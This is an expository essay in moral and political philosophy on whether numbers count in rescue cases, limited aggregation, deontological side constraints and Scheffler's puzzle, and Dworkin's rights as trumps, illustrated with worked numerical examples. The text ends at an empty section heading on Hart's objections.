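Harsanyi's method treats five deaths as five times as bad as one. The American philosopher John Taurek denied this in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He used a case like Foot's scarce drug, in which David needs the whole supply, which could instead save five strangers. Taurek thought that if David owned the drug, he could use it to save himself, since he need not value the strangers' lives above his own. Taurek then asked why a bystander who owned the drug should have to see things differently, since none of the five would lose more by dying than David would.

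Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each of the six an even chance. On average three people would die, whereas only one would die if the owner saved the five. He did not regard the higher average as bad in itself, because he thought an outcome can only be worse *for* somebody, and none of the five suffers five deaths.

Wu develops an argument from a posthumously published paper by Taurek. Some quantities, such as weight, add up across people, but others, such as sprinting ability, do not. If one person runs a hundred metres in nineteen seconds and another in twenty, they have no combined sprinting ability that might exceed Usain Bolt's. Wu thinks the moral importance of what happens to people is more like sprinting ability, because it depends on each person's point of view, as curiosity and surprise do.

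The analogy shows that we cannot assume harms add up just because they come in degrees, but it is less convincing as an argument for tossing a coin. If a ferry sinks and a lifeboat can reach either one passenger or four hundred, few people would think the crew should leave the choice to chance. Derek Parfit replied to Taurek that "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Chappell makes the same point about the Holocaust, noting that nobody could grasp its full horror by considering a single victim.

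T. M. Scanlon, another opponent of utilitarianism, tried to justify saving more people without adding up their claims. Suppose a rescuer can save either Alice or Carol. Their claims are equal, so the rescuer may save either. Then suppose Bob is with Carol, and the rescuer can save both of them or Alice. If the rescuer may still choose Alice, Bob can complain that his presence has made no difference, as if his life had no value. Alice has no such complaint if the rescuer saves the other two, so Bob's claim breaks the tie in their favour.

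Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, reports that this argument has not persuaded the critics. Wu objects, among other things, that it works only when there is a tie to break. It seems better to give Alice $1,000 than to give Carol $900, but better still to give Bob and Carol $900 each. Alice and Carol were not tied, so Bob cannot be a tie-breaker. Wu proposes instead that one may appeal to Alice's interests to justify a decision to one other person, but not to two. This accounts for both the money case and the rescue case without adding up benefits, though it comes close to counting people.

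### The man in the transmitter room

Scanlon had a good reason to avoid adding up different people's benefits. In his best-known example, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an accident traps Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. The match has an hour left, and Jones's injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thought the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

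Suppose that an hour of shocks reduces Jones's welfare by 10,000 units and that missing fifteen minutes of the match reduces each viewer's welfare by one unit. The viewers' total loss exceeds his if there are more than 10,000 of them. If there are 20 million, it is 2,000 times his. If we decide by adding up losses, the station should then keep broadcasting even if 1,998 other engineers were trapped with him.

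A utilitarian can question the figures, but raising Jones's pain a hundredfold only raises the number of viewers needed to outweigh it to a million. A better reply is that people cannot imagine 20 million disappointments and so underestimate them. This reply has some force, since few people react very differently to a million and a billion. But a clearer picture would not obviously help the viewers' case, because someone who thought carefully about each viewer in turn would find that all 20 million were mildly annoyed and none was in agony.

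Norcross has also argued that we accept such trades all the time, for instance when a country lets people drive at speeds that it knows will kill some of them. Suppose a lower limit would save 1,000 lives a year among 50 million motorists, but cost each of them 40 hours. Each would reduce their own risk of death by one in 50,000, which for someone with 40 years to live is worth about seven hours. So every motorist could reasonably prefer the higher limit for their own sake. Jones can't say the same about the broadcast once the shocks have started. (He might have accepted a tiny risk of such an accident when he took the job, and a station that never broadcast anything would have no transmitter rooms to be trapped in.)

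### Combining only comparable claims

If the station compares Jones's claim with each viewer's separately, his is easily the strongest. But this method also favours saving one person from death over saving a million from paraplegia, which many people find hard to accept. Alex Voorhoeve proposed a compromise, often called limited aggregation, in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), and defended it further in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015). It adds up claims only when they are close enough in strength to the strongest claim on the other side.

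Each person whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is "relevant" if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. One then chooses the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength. Enough people facing paraplegia can therefore outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with headaches can.

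Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophers and philosophy students. Of these, 64 per cent gave this pair of answers, 31 per cent thought that no number of cases of either condition could outweigh a death, and only 4 per cent agreed with the utilitarian that enough cases of either could. Voorhoeve points out that the sample was not representative and that people interested in the question were probably more likely to reply.

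He needed a principled way to tell relevant claims from irrelevant ones, and based it on how far people may favour themselves. Someone facing paraplegia may use his only dose of medicine on himself, even if a stranger will die without it, though giving it up would be generous. But nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache. So an outsider can sympathise with the wish to come before the stranger in the first case, but not in the second. By this test the viewers' claims are irrelevant, because none of them would be entitled to leave Jones in agony for fifteen minutes of football.

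John Halstead objected that one can always adjust a theory to fit common opinion, and that such adjustments are ad hoc without an independent reason for them. Voorhoeve's appeal to permissible self-concern at least provides an independent reason, but it leaves the boundary vague because people disagree about how much a person must give up to save a stranger.

### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton raised a more technical objection in 2018. James Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, explains it with his own examples. Suppose that four lost limbs are exactly as serious as one death, and four lost fingers exactly as serious as one case of paraplegia, but that a lost finger is irrelevant to a death. A hospital that accepts limited aggregation would then choose as follows:

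| Choice | Whom the hospital should save |
|---|---|
| One person from death, or five from losing a limb | The five |
| A hundred people from paraplegia, or a thousand from losing a finger | The thousand |
| One person from death, or a thousand from losing a finger | The one |
| A hundred people from paraplegia, or five from losing a limb | The hundred |

Suppose the hospital can treat only one of two wards. One has the dying man and the hundred people facing paraplegia, and the other has the patients about to lose limbs and fingers. The first two rows suggest treating the patients about to lose limbs and fingers, while the last two suggest treating the other ward.

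If the hospital chooses to save the limbs and fingers, the result is bizarre. Suppose the wards first hold only the dying man and the thousand people about to lose fingers, so that he has priority. Then a hundred people facing paraplegia are added to his ward, and five people about to lose a limb are added to the other. His ward now loses the treatment because it received more new patients than the other ward, and in a worse condition.

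If the hospital chooses the ward with the dying man, it avoids this but must give up the principle that combining two winning groups produces a winning group. Hart is willing to do so. He compares the wards to football teams, where one side may have the better player in every position and still lose because its players don't work well together. In the same way, the importance of a lost finger depends on which other claims are present. He proposes matching each claim first with the relevant claims closest to it in strength. The people facing paraplegia then cancel out the five lost limbs, nothing is left to outweigh the death, and the lost fingers become irrelevant.

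Horton had anticipated an answer like this. He imagined a rescuer with two pairs of buttons, one for each of the first two choices in the table, who can press one button in each pair. He argued that it would be absurd if the right choice depended on whether the rescuer's arms were long enough to press a button in each pair at once. Hart replies that arm length makes no difference. Since either choice leaves the other open, the rescuer should make them separately. They count as a single choice only if pressing one button prevents the rescuer from pressing another.

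This removes the absurdity about arms, but a similar one remains. An administrator who merges two budgets, so that the hospital must treat one pair of groups or the other, can change who lives without changing anybody's condition, which gives the dying man a strong reason to want the merger.

Horton raised another objection to limited aggregation in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020), based on cases that involve risk and several decisions. In *Aggregation and Reductio* (2021), Wu argued that the objection does not depend on risk. According to Wu, limited aggregation actually conflicts with certain principles about choosing over time, and its supporters can reject those principles.

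In *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, however, Wu argues against the compromise. He imagines an unfathomably large audience waiting a few extra minutes for an opera because the stage manager forgot to call the conductor. Nobody is in danger, so no stronger claim makes the audience's claims irrelevant. If the delay is still trivial, this suggests that such claims never add up. If it is a catastrophe, people's intuitions about huge numbers of small harms are badly wrong, and those intuitions were the main evidence for limited aggregation.

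A supporter could say that the delay has no fixed importance apart from the alternatives, but Wu finds this baffling, since people readily judge that a leaking pipe matters more than a wobbly table without asking what either would cost to fix. Kirsten Mann, in *The Relevance View* (2026), is more sympathetic to the idea that reasons depend on comparisons. Mann defends limited aggregation against the charge that vast numbers make the intuitions unreliable, but argues that to handle choices among more than two options, its supporters must accept that reasons to help people are "binary contrastive", meaning roughly that they hold between one option and another. If so, Wu's question about the delay has no answer until someone specifies what the audience's wait is being compared with. This departs from the ordinary idea that some things are simply worse than others, and whether limited aggregation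 is worth that departure depends on how sure one is about Jones.

Voorhoeve and Mann both present limited aggregation as an account of whom to help, and someone who believes in rights has to restrict it to that question. In the surgeon's case, the patients and the young man all stand to lose their lives, so their claims are equally strong, and the principle would combine the five against the one. The result might be even worse for the travellers. If nobody may let a stranger die to avoid three weeks of confinement, the travellers' claims are irrelevant when a life is at stake, and the authority could lock up any number of them to save one person who was certain to die otherwise.

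## Rights as constraints, and why one may not violate a right to prevent more violations

Nozick thought that rights determine which acts are permissible before anyone compares claims to help. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he described them as "moral side constraints upon what we may do" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights*, 2022). If the healthy traveller has a right of this kind against confinement, the authority may not lock her up to save a stranger's life, even though the stranger would lose far more than she would.

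### Goals and side constraints

A goal is something a person tries to achieve as fully as possible, whereas a side constraint limits what the person may do in pursuit of any goal. For example, a taxi driver has the goal of reaching the airport quickly and is under a constraint not to run people over on the way. She complies with the constraint by running nobody over. It does not require her to reduce the number of people other drivers run over, and it does not allow her to hit one pedestrian to scare two reckless drivers into slowing down.

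Nozick contrasted his view with a "utilitarianism of rights", which makes respect for rights a goal. On that theory, the right act is the one that minimises the total of violations, weighted by seriousness. It differs from ordinary utilitarianism in forbidding the surgeon to kill the young man. The five patients are dying of organ failure, which violates nobody's rights, so killing him would add a violation without preventing any. But the theory is still consequentialist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology points out.

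Nozick and the utilitarian of rights disagree when violating one right would prevent several violations. Suppose, in a variation on Foot's hostage case, that five gangsters will each murder a different hostage unless a judge has a prisoner hanged. The judge knows the prisoner is innocent, so hanging him would be murder. The gangsters will keep their word, and nobody else will ever learn the truth. A utilitarian of rights would tell the judge to hang the prisoner, since one murder is fewer than five, but Nozick would say that the judge may not do so.

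Most people agree with Nozick about such cases, but their agreement does not explain why he is right. He explained it by saying that persons are separate. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that he slides from "to some extent" to "entirely" in the chapter where he gives this explanation. An argument that rights limit the pursuit of good to some extent does not show that they limit it entirely.

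Brink finds it unclear whether Nozick thought that a right defeats the reasons for violating it or disables them. If the prisoner's right defeats them, the hostages' lives are a reason to hang him, but his right is a stronger reason not to. If it disables them, saving the hostages is no reason to hang him, just as a student's need for a scholarship is no reason to give her a higher mark.

### Scheffler's puzzle

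Scheffler found constraints of this kind puzzling. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), he argued that people are always permitted to do what is best overall, though not always required to. *The Right, the All Right, and the Good*, Lichtenberg's (1983) review of the book, quotes Scheffler's question to anyone who believes in constraints. He asked what makes it impermissible for someone to "victimize someone else even in order to minimize victimizations" that are equally objectionable from an impersonal standpoint, not why victimising people is objectionable. In the judge's case, the question is why, if murder is so bad, it is wrong for him to do what leads to the fewest murders.

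Many natural answers fail because they explain only why murder is bad. If murder is worse than accidental death because it treats a person as a thing, then the five murders the gangsters are about to commit are worse for the same reason. Suppose that each death counts as a loss of 1 and that its being a murder adds 100. Hanging the prisoner then results in a loss of 101, and refusing results in a loss of 505. Raising the 100 to 1,000 makes the difference larger.

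The judge could refuse to add up the murders, as Taurek refused to add up deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains why this has a serious drawback. In the ordinary tram case, no constraint forbids turning the tram, but if five deaths are no worse than one, saving the five is no reason to turn it. And if the tram were heading for the one man, the number of people on the other track would be no reason against turning it towards them.

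*Intuition, System, and the "paradox" of deontology* traces one version of the puzzle to the assumption that the role of agency is to bring about goodness. Someone who rejects this assumption can say that the judge should respect rights himself rather than try to maximize respect for them. An honest person similarly tells the truth and does not lie to make others more truthful. The comparison shows that this attitude is familiar and coherent, but it does not explain why murder calls for the same attitude when people plainly should try to reduce the total amount of disease or poverty.

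### The judge's own murders

Deontologists usually answer that the judge has a special reason not to commit murder himself. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative. Brink explains that an agent-relative reason refers essentially to the person who has it, while an agent-neutral reason does not. Everybody can share the aim of having as few murders as possible. But if each person's aim is "that I murder nobody", the judge and the gangsters have different aims, and the judge fully achieves his by refusing. Many people accept similar reasons in family life, and think a parent may save their own child instead of two children they don't know.

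This judge seems to critics to care more about avoiding wrongdoing himself than about five lives. Lichtenberg mentions the charge of self-indulgence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that the focus on one's own agency has a "narcissistic flavor".

Lichtenberg argued that Scheffler was badly placed to make this criticism. Scheffler allowed people to pursue their own projects even when giving them up would do more good, because people naturally care about their projects more than an impartial observer would. Lichtenberg asked why they may not also take their own moral purity more seriously than an observer would. She added that his puzzle applies to his own view. If it is so important for people to live their own lives, it seems irrational not to sacrifice one's own projects when this would let more people pursue theirs. She still agreed with his conclusion that one may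 do an awful thing to prevent more awful things.

A better reply to the critics is that "agent-relative" describes the form of the judge's reason, not what he is thinking about. A decent judge who refuses is probably thinking about the prisoner rather than his own purity. But then something about the prisoner has to explain the constraint.

The agent-relative answer also has trouble when all the murders would be the judge's own. Suppose he has poisoned five people and now regrets it, but can make the antidote only by killing a sixth. If he aims to commit as few murders as possible, he should kill the sixth, because otherwise he will have murdered five. Hammerton argued in 2020 that constraints, if there are any, are "maximizing rules", which suggests that each person should keep their own violations to a minimum. Many people would still say the judge may not kill the sixth person. His aim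 could instead be not to murder anybody *now*, but it is hard to see why the present moment should matter so much.

### Inviolability as a status

Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel tried to explain why one may not violate a right to prevent more violations by appealing to the moral status of everyone involved. In *Personal Rights and Public Space* (1995), Nagel treated rights as giving each person a status of inviolability, which does not depend on costs and benefits.

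Kamm's version relies on the difference between what happens to people and what others may do to them. If the judge refuses to hang the prisoner, the gangsters murder the five hostages, but they wrong them, because the hostages are still people whom nobody may murder. If morality allowed the judge to hang the prisoner, it would also allow others to murder any of the hostages whenever that would prevent enough murders. Everybody would then have a lower status, including the people the permission saved. So a constraint can express how much each person matters even when obeying it leads to more murders.

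This answers part of Scheffler's puzzle. The constraint expresses people's inviolability, and the judge cannot make anyone more inviolable by hanging the prisoner, even though doing so can reduce the number of murders.

Shelly Kagan replied that a person's claim to be saved could also express high status. If the judge may hang the prisoner, the hostages matter so much that others may kill to rescue them. If he may not, everyone has more protection from being sacrificed but a weaker claim to be saved. Kamm and Nagel therefore need a reason to think that protection from sacrifice expresses a higher status than a stronger claim to be saved.

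One possible reason is that people have authority over their own lives. *Personal Sovereignty and Our Moral Rights to Non-Interference* (2015) defends the inviolability approach, and the idea of personal sovereignty in its title suggests how such a defence might go. A constraint leaves each person in charge of their own body, whereas a right to be rescued by any means would give the hostages a claim over the prisoner's body. This seems a real difference, but it bases the constraint on the prisoner's authority over his own life, not on the general importance of persons. Someone who doubts that he has such strong authority will not be convinced by being told that people who have it have a high status.

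It is also odd to infer that people are inviolable from how good it would be if they were. It might be good to have an immortal soul, but that is not evidence that anybody has one. Kamm and Nagel can reply that they are describing a status people already recognise when they condemn the judge. This reply makes their argument less like wishful thinking, but the argument then depends on the verdict that Scheffler wanted them to explain.

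### What the judge owes the prisoner

A more direct answer starts from the duty that matches the prisoner's right. The judge owes the prisoner a duty not to murder him. He owes each hostage the same duty and will keep it, since he is not going to murder any of them. The gangsters are the ones about to break their duties to the hostages. Similarly, if a man owes Anna £100, he does not repay her by spending the money on lawyers who make five other debtors pay their own creditors.

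Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes the common intuition similarly. Each person has an obligation not to violate others, and may not break it even to prevent two other people from breaking theirs. Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, defends an answer based on the relation between an agent and her would-be victims. Such an answer is agent-relative, since the duty is the judge's, but it does not make him self-absorbed, because he refuses for the prisoner's sake.

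Some philosophers appeal to a right not to have one's body, labour or talents used without one's consent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry associates with Nozick and other libertarians. The judge can save the hostages only by using the prisoner, who has not consented. But if this right gave everyone the same reason to prevent such uses, Scheffler's puzzle would return, because the judge could prevent more of them by using one person himself. The entry therefore suggests that these philosophers do better to say that each person has their own duty not to use others.

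Knowing to whom a duty is owed does not settle how strong the duty is. A judge is supposed to protect people from gangsters, so the five hostages may have claims against him too. His refusal is justified only if his duty not to murder the prisoner outweighs his duties to protect them. Foot held that duties not to injure are generally stricter than duties to help, which is plausible but is a further premise that the relational answer does not supply. That answer therefore explains why the prisoner has a complaint better than it explains why his complaint outweighs the hostages'.

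The poisoner is a harder case, because he owes the same duty to all six people. A defender of constraints can say that he might have to give up his own life to save the five he poisoned, but that he may not take the sixth person's life, because she had no part in what he did and he has no right to sacrifice her.

### Sen's goal rights systems

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen wanted to include rights among the things people should promote, without reducing them to welfare. In *Rights and Agency* (1982), he described "goal rights systems", in which the fulfilment and violation of rights partly determine how good or bad an outcome is. Such a system can also include welfare and other goods, so a utilitarianism of rights is only the simplest version.

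In Sen's example, a gang of racists plans to beat up Ali, a London shopkeeper. His friend Donna can warn him only by breaking into another man's room and searching his papers to find out where Ali has gone. A utilitarian has to count the gang's enjoyment and, if the gang is large enough, might prefer the beating. A strict constraint against break-ins would forbid Donna to help. A goal rights system can require her to break in, because the beating would be a much more serious violation than the search. It can also count the hidden filming of the old woman as bad in itself, although she never suffered from it. These are advantages over both utilitarianism and a theory consisting only of constraints.

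Under the simplest goal rights system, however, the judge should hang the prisoner. Sen avoided this result by letting the evaluation of an outcome depend on the evaluator's position in it. A murderer can have reason to regard the outcome of his crime as worse than a bystander would. If the judge counts a murder by somebody else as 1 and one he commits himself as 6, hanging the prisoner is worse than allowing five murders by others, so he should refuse.

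Emet, in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, argues that a theory which gives everybody the same ranking of outcomes cannot capture such restrictions. An example with two judges shows the problem. Suppose neither Judge A nor Judge B may murder one person to stop the other from murdering two, and that one shared ranking has to explain both prohibitions. The ranking must then have these features:

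1. A's committing one murder is worse than B's committing two.
2. B's committing two murders is worse than B's committing one.
3. B's committing one murder is worse than A's committing two.
4. A's committing two murders is worse than A's committing one.

Together these claims imply that A's committing one murder is worse than itself, which is impossible. The contradiction disappears if each judge has his own ranking of outcomes.

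Position-dependent evaluation can therefore reproduce many of the verdicts of a constraint, but it gives the wrong verdict on the poisoner. Any of the six murders would be his, so each counts as 6 and he still does best by killing the sixth person. One could make the evaluation depend on time as well, but the theory would then seem to reproduce the constraint without explaining it. The figure of 6 is also unexplained, since the only reason to choose it is that it gives the right answer for five hostages. The theory also leaves out the prisoner's point of view. He objects to the judge's hanging him, and it would be strange to reply that the judge must refrain because the outcome would look especially bad from the judge's position.

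### What an onlooker should hope for

A constraint on what the judge may do does not settle what a stranger should want him to do. Chappell (2026), in *Replacing Unfortunate Norms*, imagines someone who sees a headline saying that the footbridge case has really happened and wonders, before reading on, whether the agent pushed. Chappell claims that a decent reader would hope that one person was killed rather than that five died, provided that no worse harm followed. If so, a benevolent reader should also hope that the judge hangs the prisoner. It is then hard to see why the judge should care more about the constraint than about what every benevolent person wants.

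One reply is that the reader should hope for neither outcome and wish instead that the gangsters would relent. That is a reasonable first wish, but it leaves open which outcome to prefer if they refuse.

Kieran Setiya's bolder reply, in *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018), argued that, in general, if a person should not harm someone to benefit others, they should not want anyone else to do so either. The onlooker should then hope that the judge refuses. Dougherty had already challenged the textbook view that constraints are agent-relative in *Agent-neutral deontology* (2013), proposing that everyone could share the aim that no one kills to prevent more killings by others. This avoids the contradiction about Judges A and B, because outcomes can now differ in why someone committed a murder as well as in who committed it.

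Setiya concluded that even a consequentialist need not kill one person to prevent more killings. He defined a consequentialist as someone who always chooses the outcome they should prefer, where what they should prefer does not depend on who they are. In *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017), Chappell rejected this definition as both too strong and too weak. In *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints* (2021), Cox and Hammerton argued that Setiya's account fails to capture some features of constraints.

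Chappell's own objection, in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), compares four outcomes. In the judge's case they are:

| Outcome | What the judge does | What the gangsters do | Murders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Spares the prisoner | Murder the hostages | 5 |
| Successful rescue | Hangs him to save the hostages | Release the hostages | 1 |
| Failed rescue | Hangs him to save the hostages | Murder them anyway | 6 |
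| Malice | Hangs him for fun | Murder the hostages | 6 |

On Setiya's view, the onlooker should prefer refusal to a successful rescue. Everyone should vastly prefer a successful rescue to a failed one, which involves the same hanging and five more murders. A failed rescue is no worse than malice, because the judge at least meant well. Together, these rankings imply that refusal is vastly better than malice, but it is better by only one ordinary murder.

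These preferences do not fit on one scale. If refusal scores −5 and malice −6, a successful rescue must score below −5 and a failed rescue at least −6. Success and failure then differ by less than one point, the weight given to a single murder, although five lives depend on whether the rescue succeeds. Chappell concludes that such a deontologist cannot take murder seriously enough.

Setiya argues that when the hostages will die unless someone wrongly kills another person, "the damage has been done", and hanging the prisoner only makes things worse. Chappell answers that this gives far too little weight to whether the hostages live. Someone who hears that the prisoner is dead should still desperately want the gangsters to keep their word and spare the hostages.

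A defender could instead reject the single scale. If the prisoner's right removes the reasons for violating it, the hostages' lives are no reason to want the judge to hang him. Once he is dead, they are a strong reason to want the gangsters to release the hostages, because this no longer requires wronging anybody. The hostages' lives would count fully when comparing a hanging that saves them with one that fails to, but not when comparing a hanging that saves them with the judge's refusal to hang him. The defender would then have to give up the ordinary idea that each outcome has a fixed degree of badness, as Mann thought supporters of limited aggregation must also do.

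Setiya's view faces another difficulty, which a reader raised in the comments on Chappell's *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021). Six killers each want to murder a different victim for fun, but if the sixth succeeds, the other five will fail. Chappell agreed that an impartial onlooker should apparently prefer the sixth to succeed, and was not sure how to reconcile this with what deontologists should say about killing someone as a means. Suppose the judge hangs the prisoner out of spite and this happens to satisfy the gangsters. If the onlooker should prefer this to five murders, but oppose the same hanging when the judge does it to save the hostages, then a worse motive makes the hanging more welcome, which is very hard to believe.

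Many deontologists therefore accept that the onlooker may hope for the hanging, and hold only that the judge may not carry it out. Chappell calls this "quiet" deontology in *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*. He reports that nearly every deontologist who commented on the paper ended up endorsing this position, and that one journal rejected the paper as too obvious. He finds the position strange. In his article on agent-neutral constraints, he imagines an onlooker at the footbridge who shouts "Push!" to a man on the bridge but refuses to push anyone himself because that would be wrong. The man protests that it would be wrong for him too, and the onlooker replies that this is no concern of his.

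Chappell also thinks that quiet deontologists should stop obstructing policies that do good. In his example, one utilitarian and several quiet deontologists vote on whether a robot will push the man off the footbridge, and a majority of the votes cast decides. Since the deontologists want the five to survive, he argues, they should abstain and let the utilitarian decide. He applies the same reasoning to disputes about kidney markets and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

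The conclusion does not follow if people also owe something to victims whom they could easily protect. Another commenter suggested that it is wrong to let someone die as a means to saving others, for example by leaving an injured man untreated so that surgeons can use his organs. The deontologists might then have to vote against pushing, while regretting the result. Alexander and Ferzan note in *The Violator of Deontological Constraints* (2018) that philosophers have paid little attention to whether onlookers may prevent wrongs that produce the best outcome. In real politics, quiet deontologists can also object more simply that officials who claim that violating a right will do good are often mistaken.

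In 2026 Chappell argued that either consequentialism is correct or morality is "lamentable", and that if it is lamentable, benevolent people have reason to work together against it. A quiet deontologist can accept that the judge's duty has lamentable results and still uphold the duty. Hoping for an outcome does not entitle anyone to use whatever means would achieve it. The trustees of a poor hospital may hope that a rich man leaves it his money, but they may not forge his will. Chappell could reply that this only shows how useful the rules about wills are, and that people should teach whichever rules have the best results. But he recommends teaching consequentialism only to those competent to follow it successfully, such as "young angels". His own argument may therefore support teaching human judges that they must never hang an innocent prisoner.

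## Rights as trumps over collective goals

Legislatures often have to decide whether to restrict what a few people do because many others would be better off. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin described rights as "trumps over some background justification for political decisions", meaning a justification that sets a goal for the whole community, such as the general welfare. If someone has such a right, officials act wrongly in violating it even if they correctly believe that doing so would make the community better off.

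Dworkin calls rights trumps because they defeat appeals to the general welfare, as the two of trumps in bridge beats the ace of any other suit. The metaphor does not explain how they do so, and his readers have understood it in two ways.

### Extra weight or excluded reasons

On the first reading, which Regan (1978) set out in *Glosses on Dworkin*, the basic purpose of government is to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible, and a right gives certain preferences more weight than others of the same intensity. This explains Dworkin's remark that he had no right to drive up Lexington Avenue, because the government could make it one-way downtown whenever this was in the general interest. Nobody has a right to a liberty that the government may restrict for the slightest net gain. Restricting a liberty that people do have a right to requires a larger gain, though the gain might not have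 to be much larger if the right is weak.

The reading also explains why there can be no universal right to one's own welfare. Such a right would give extra weight to every preference of every person, so the relative weights of those preferences would not change. A right to a minimum level of welfare is possible because it adds weight only to the preferences that a person must satisfy to reach the minimum.

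On the second reading, a right excludes certain reasons from being weighed at all. Waldron (2000), in *Pildes on Dworkin's Theory of Rights*, held that Dworkin's rights limit the kinds of reason a state may use to justify its actions. He was correcting the legal scholar Richard Pildes, who in *Why Rights Are Not Trumps* (1998) had taken the image of trumps to mean that rights protect individual interests against judgements about the common good, and had argued that constitutional rights often work differently in practice. Pildes (2000), in *Dworkin's Two Conceptions of Rights*, replied that both ideas appear in Dworkin's writings. He called them the "immunities" conception (not in Hohfeld's sense) and the "reason-restraining" conception, and defended the common association of *Taking Rights Seriously* with the first.

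Dworkin's 1981 essay clearly supports Waldron's reading. But Regan, a sympathetic reader of Dworkin's earlier book, took its central idea to be that rights have extra weight and treated the passages about excluded preferences as a digression, so Pildes's reading was not unreasonable. The difference matters beyond the interpretation of Dworkin because the two readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same policy.

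### A sect and its neighbours

Suppose a town council is considering a ban on meetings held by ten members of a religious sect. Each believer would lose 20 units of welfare, or 200 in all. The ban would please 90 neighbours, who would each gain 3 units, or 270 in all. If the council decides only by adding up gains and losses, it will approve the ban, because the net gain is 70 units.

Now suppose the believers have a right to meet, and that this right increases the weight of their preference by half. Their loss then counts as 300, and the ban fails.

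If the right instead excludes certain reasons, the result depends on why the ban would please the neighbours. In *Taking Rights Seriously*, Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what a person has or does, from external preferences, which are about what other people should have or do. A neighbour's wish for a quiet evening is personal, while a wish that the sect would stop worshipping because the neighbour finds its beliefs contemptible is external. Dworkin wanted to keep external preferences out of the calculation. If the neighbours only disapprove of the sect, this removes all 270 units and the ban fails. If they only want quiet, all 270 units still count and the ban stands.

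| How the council decides | Neighbours disapprove of the sect | Neighbours want quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every preference equally | Ban (270 against 200) | Ban (270 against 200) |
| Gives the believers extra weight | No ban (270 against 300) | No ban (270 against 300) |
| Excludes external preferences | No ban (0 against 200) | Ban (270 against 200) |

The readings also give different results as the number of neighbours grows. If 900 neighbours disapprove, their 2,700 units outweigh the believers' 300, so the extra weight no longer protects the believers. The filter would protect them even if a million people disapproved. But if the neighbours want quiet, 67 of them are enough to outweigh the believers under the filter, by 201 units to 200.

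So the filter fully protects the believers from a ban based on other people's contempt, but not from one based on other people's convenience. Worship also gets no special protection, because ten people who met to play cards would be protected in the same way if they would lose as much from a ban.

The council might find something better than a ban, such as soundproofing the hall. A utilitarian would prefer this too if it were cheap enough. But if the hall cannot be soundproofed, the filter gives the believers no further argument.

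### Why disapproval should not count

Dworkin's case for the filter starts from utilitarianism. He doubted that any familiar form of utilitarianism was the best political theory, but he thought an informal version was influential in Western politics, and he asked which rights its supporters should accept. He thought utilitarianism was attractive largely because it treats people as equals by counting everyone's preferences alike.

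He imagined a community in which one woman, Sarah, is unusually popular. A constitution that counted her preferences twice would plainly not treat people as equals. He then supposed that the constitution counts everyone's preferences once, but that many people love Sarah, want the government to give her preferences double weight, and are unhappy when it does not. If their wishes about her count, Sarah will receive much more than she otherwise would, and the apparently neutral constitution will have much the same effect as the biased one.

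A utilitarian can reply that the constitution counts only her admirers' disappointment, whether or not Sarah deserves more. Dworkin thought that this reply contained a contradiction, which he illustrated with a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Utilitarianism holds that everyone's preferences count equally, so it implies that the Nazi's theory of justice is false and that officials should oppose it. Officials cannot consistently have a duty to defeat the theory and also a duty to satisfy its believers' preferences as energetically as anyone else's.

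Because officials cannot easily sort preferences one by one, Dworkin proposed rights as a practical way to achieve the same result. One is a right to "moral independence", which forbids putting people at a disadvantage merely because officials or fellow citizens think their way of life ignoble or wrong. Under this right, the council may not justify restricting the sect's meetings by arguing that its worship is degrading, or that most of the town thinks so and finds it painful to contemplate. It could still restrict the meetings if they caused violence, just as a government would have a reason to ban Shakespeare or the Bible if they turned out to cause crime.

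The charge of contradiction is most convincing against a utilitarian who thinks that people are equally *entitled* to have their preferences satisfied, and less so against one who simply thinks that suffering is bad. The second can agree that the neighbours' opinion of the sect is false and still count the distress that the meetings cause them, as a doctor treats a patient's anxiety about an imaginary illness. Excluding this distress requires the further moral premise that people should not lose their liberty because others despise them. Most people would probably accept that premise, but it does not follow from counting everybody equally.

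### When motives are mixed

The neighbours may want quiet and also dislike the sect. If the council could measure the two motives separately, the ban would fail if disapproval of the sect accounted for more than 70 of the 270 units. Dworkin doubted that anyone could separate such motives, even with perfect information about people, because our ordinary words for motives are not precise enough. For example, a man who objects to pornographic posters on his way to the grocer may want to protect his own attitude to sex, but that attitude is partly a moral opinion.

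One solution would be to discard any preference that might be mixed with disapproval. Dworkin thought this would be unfair to people with serious hopes for their own lives and their children's. He preferred to allow a restriction based on mixed motives as long as it does no serious damage to those it restricts. A town could therefore confine pornography shops to certain districts if customers did not have to travel further than people shopping for diamonds or second-hand books. It could not forbid the shops to post their goods in plain brown wrapping, because that rule would be intended to embarrass the customers.

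Under this test, the council could make the believers finish by ten o'clock but could not shut their meetings down. This seems sensible, but to reach that result the council has to judge how much the meetings matter to the believers, and the filter was supposed to protect people without ranking their liberties by importance.

### Hart's objections

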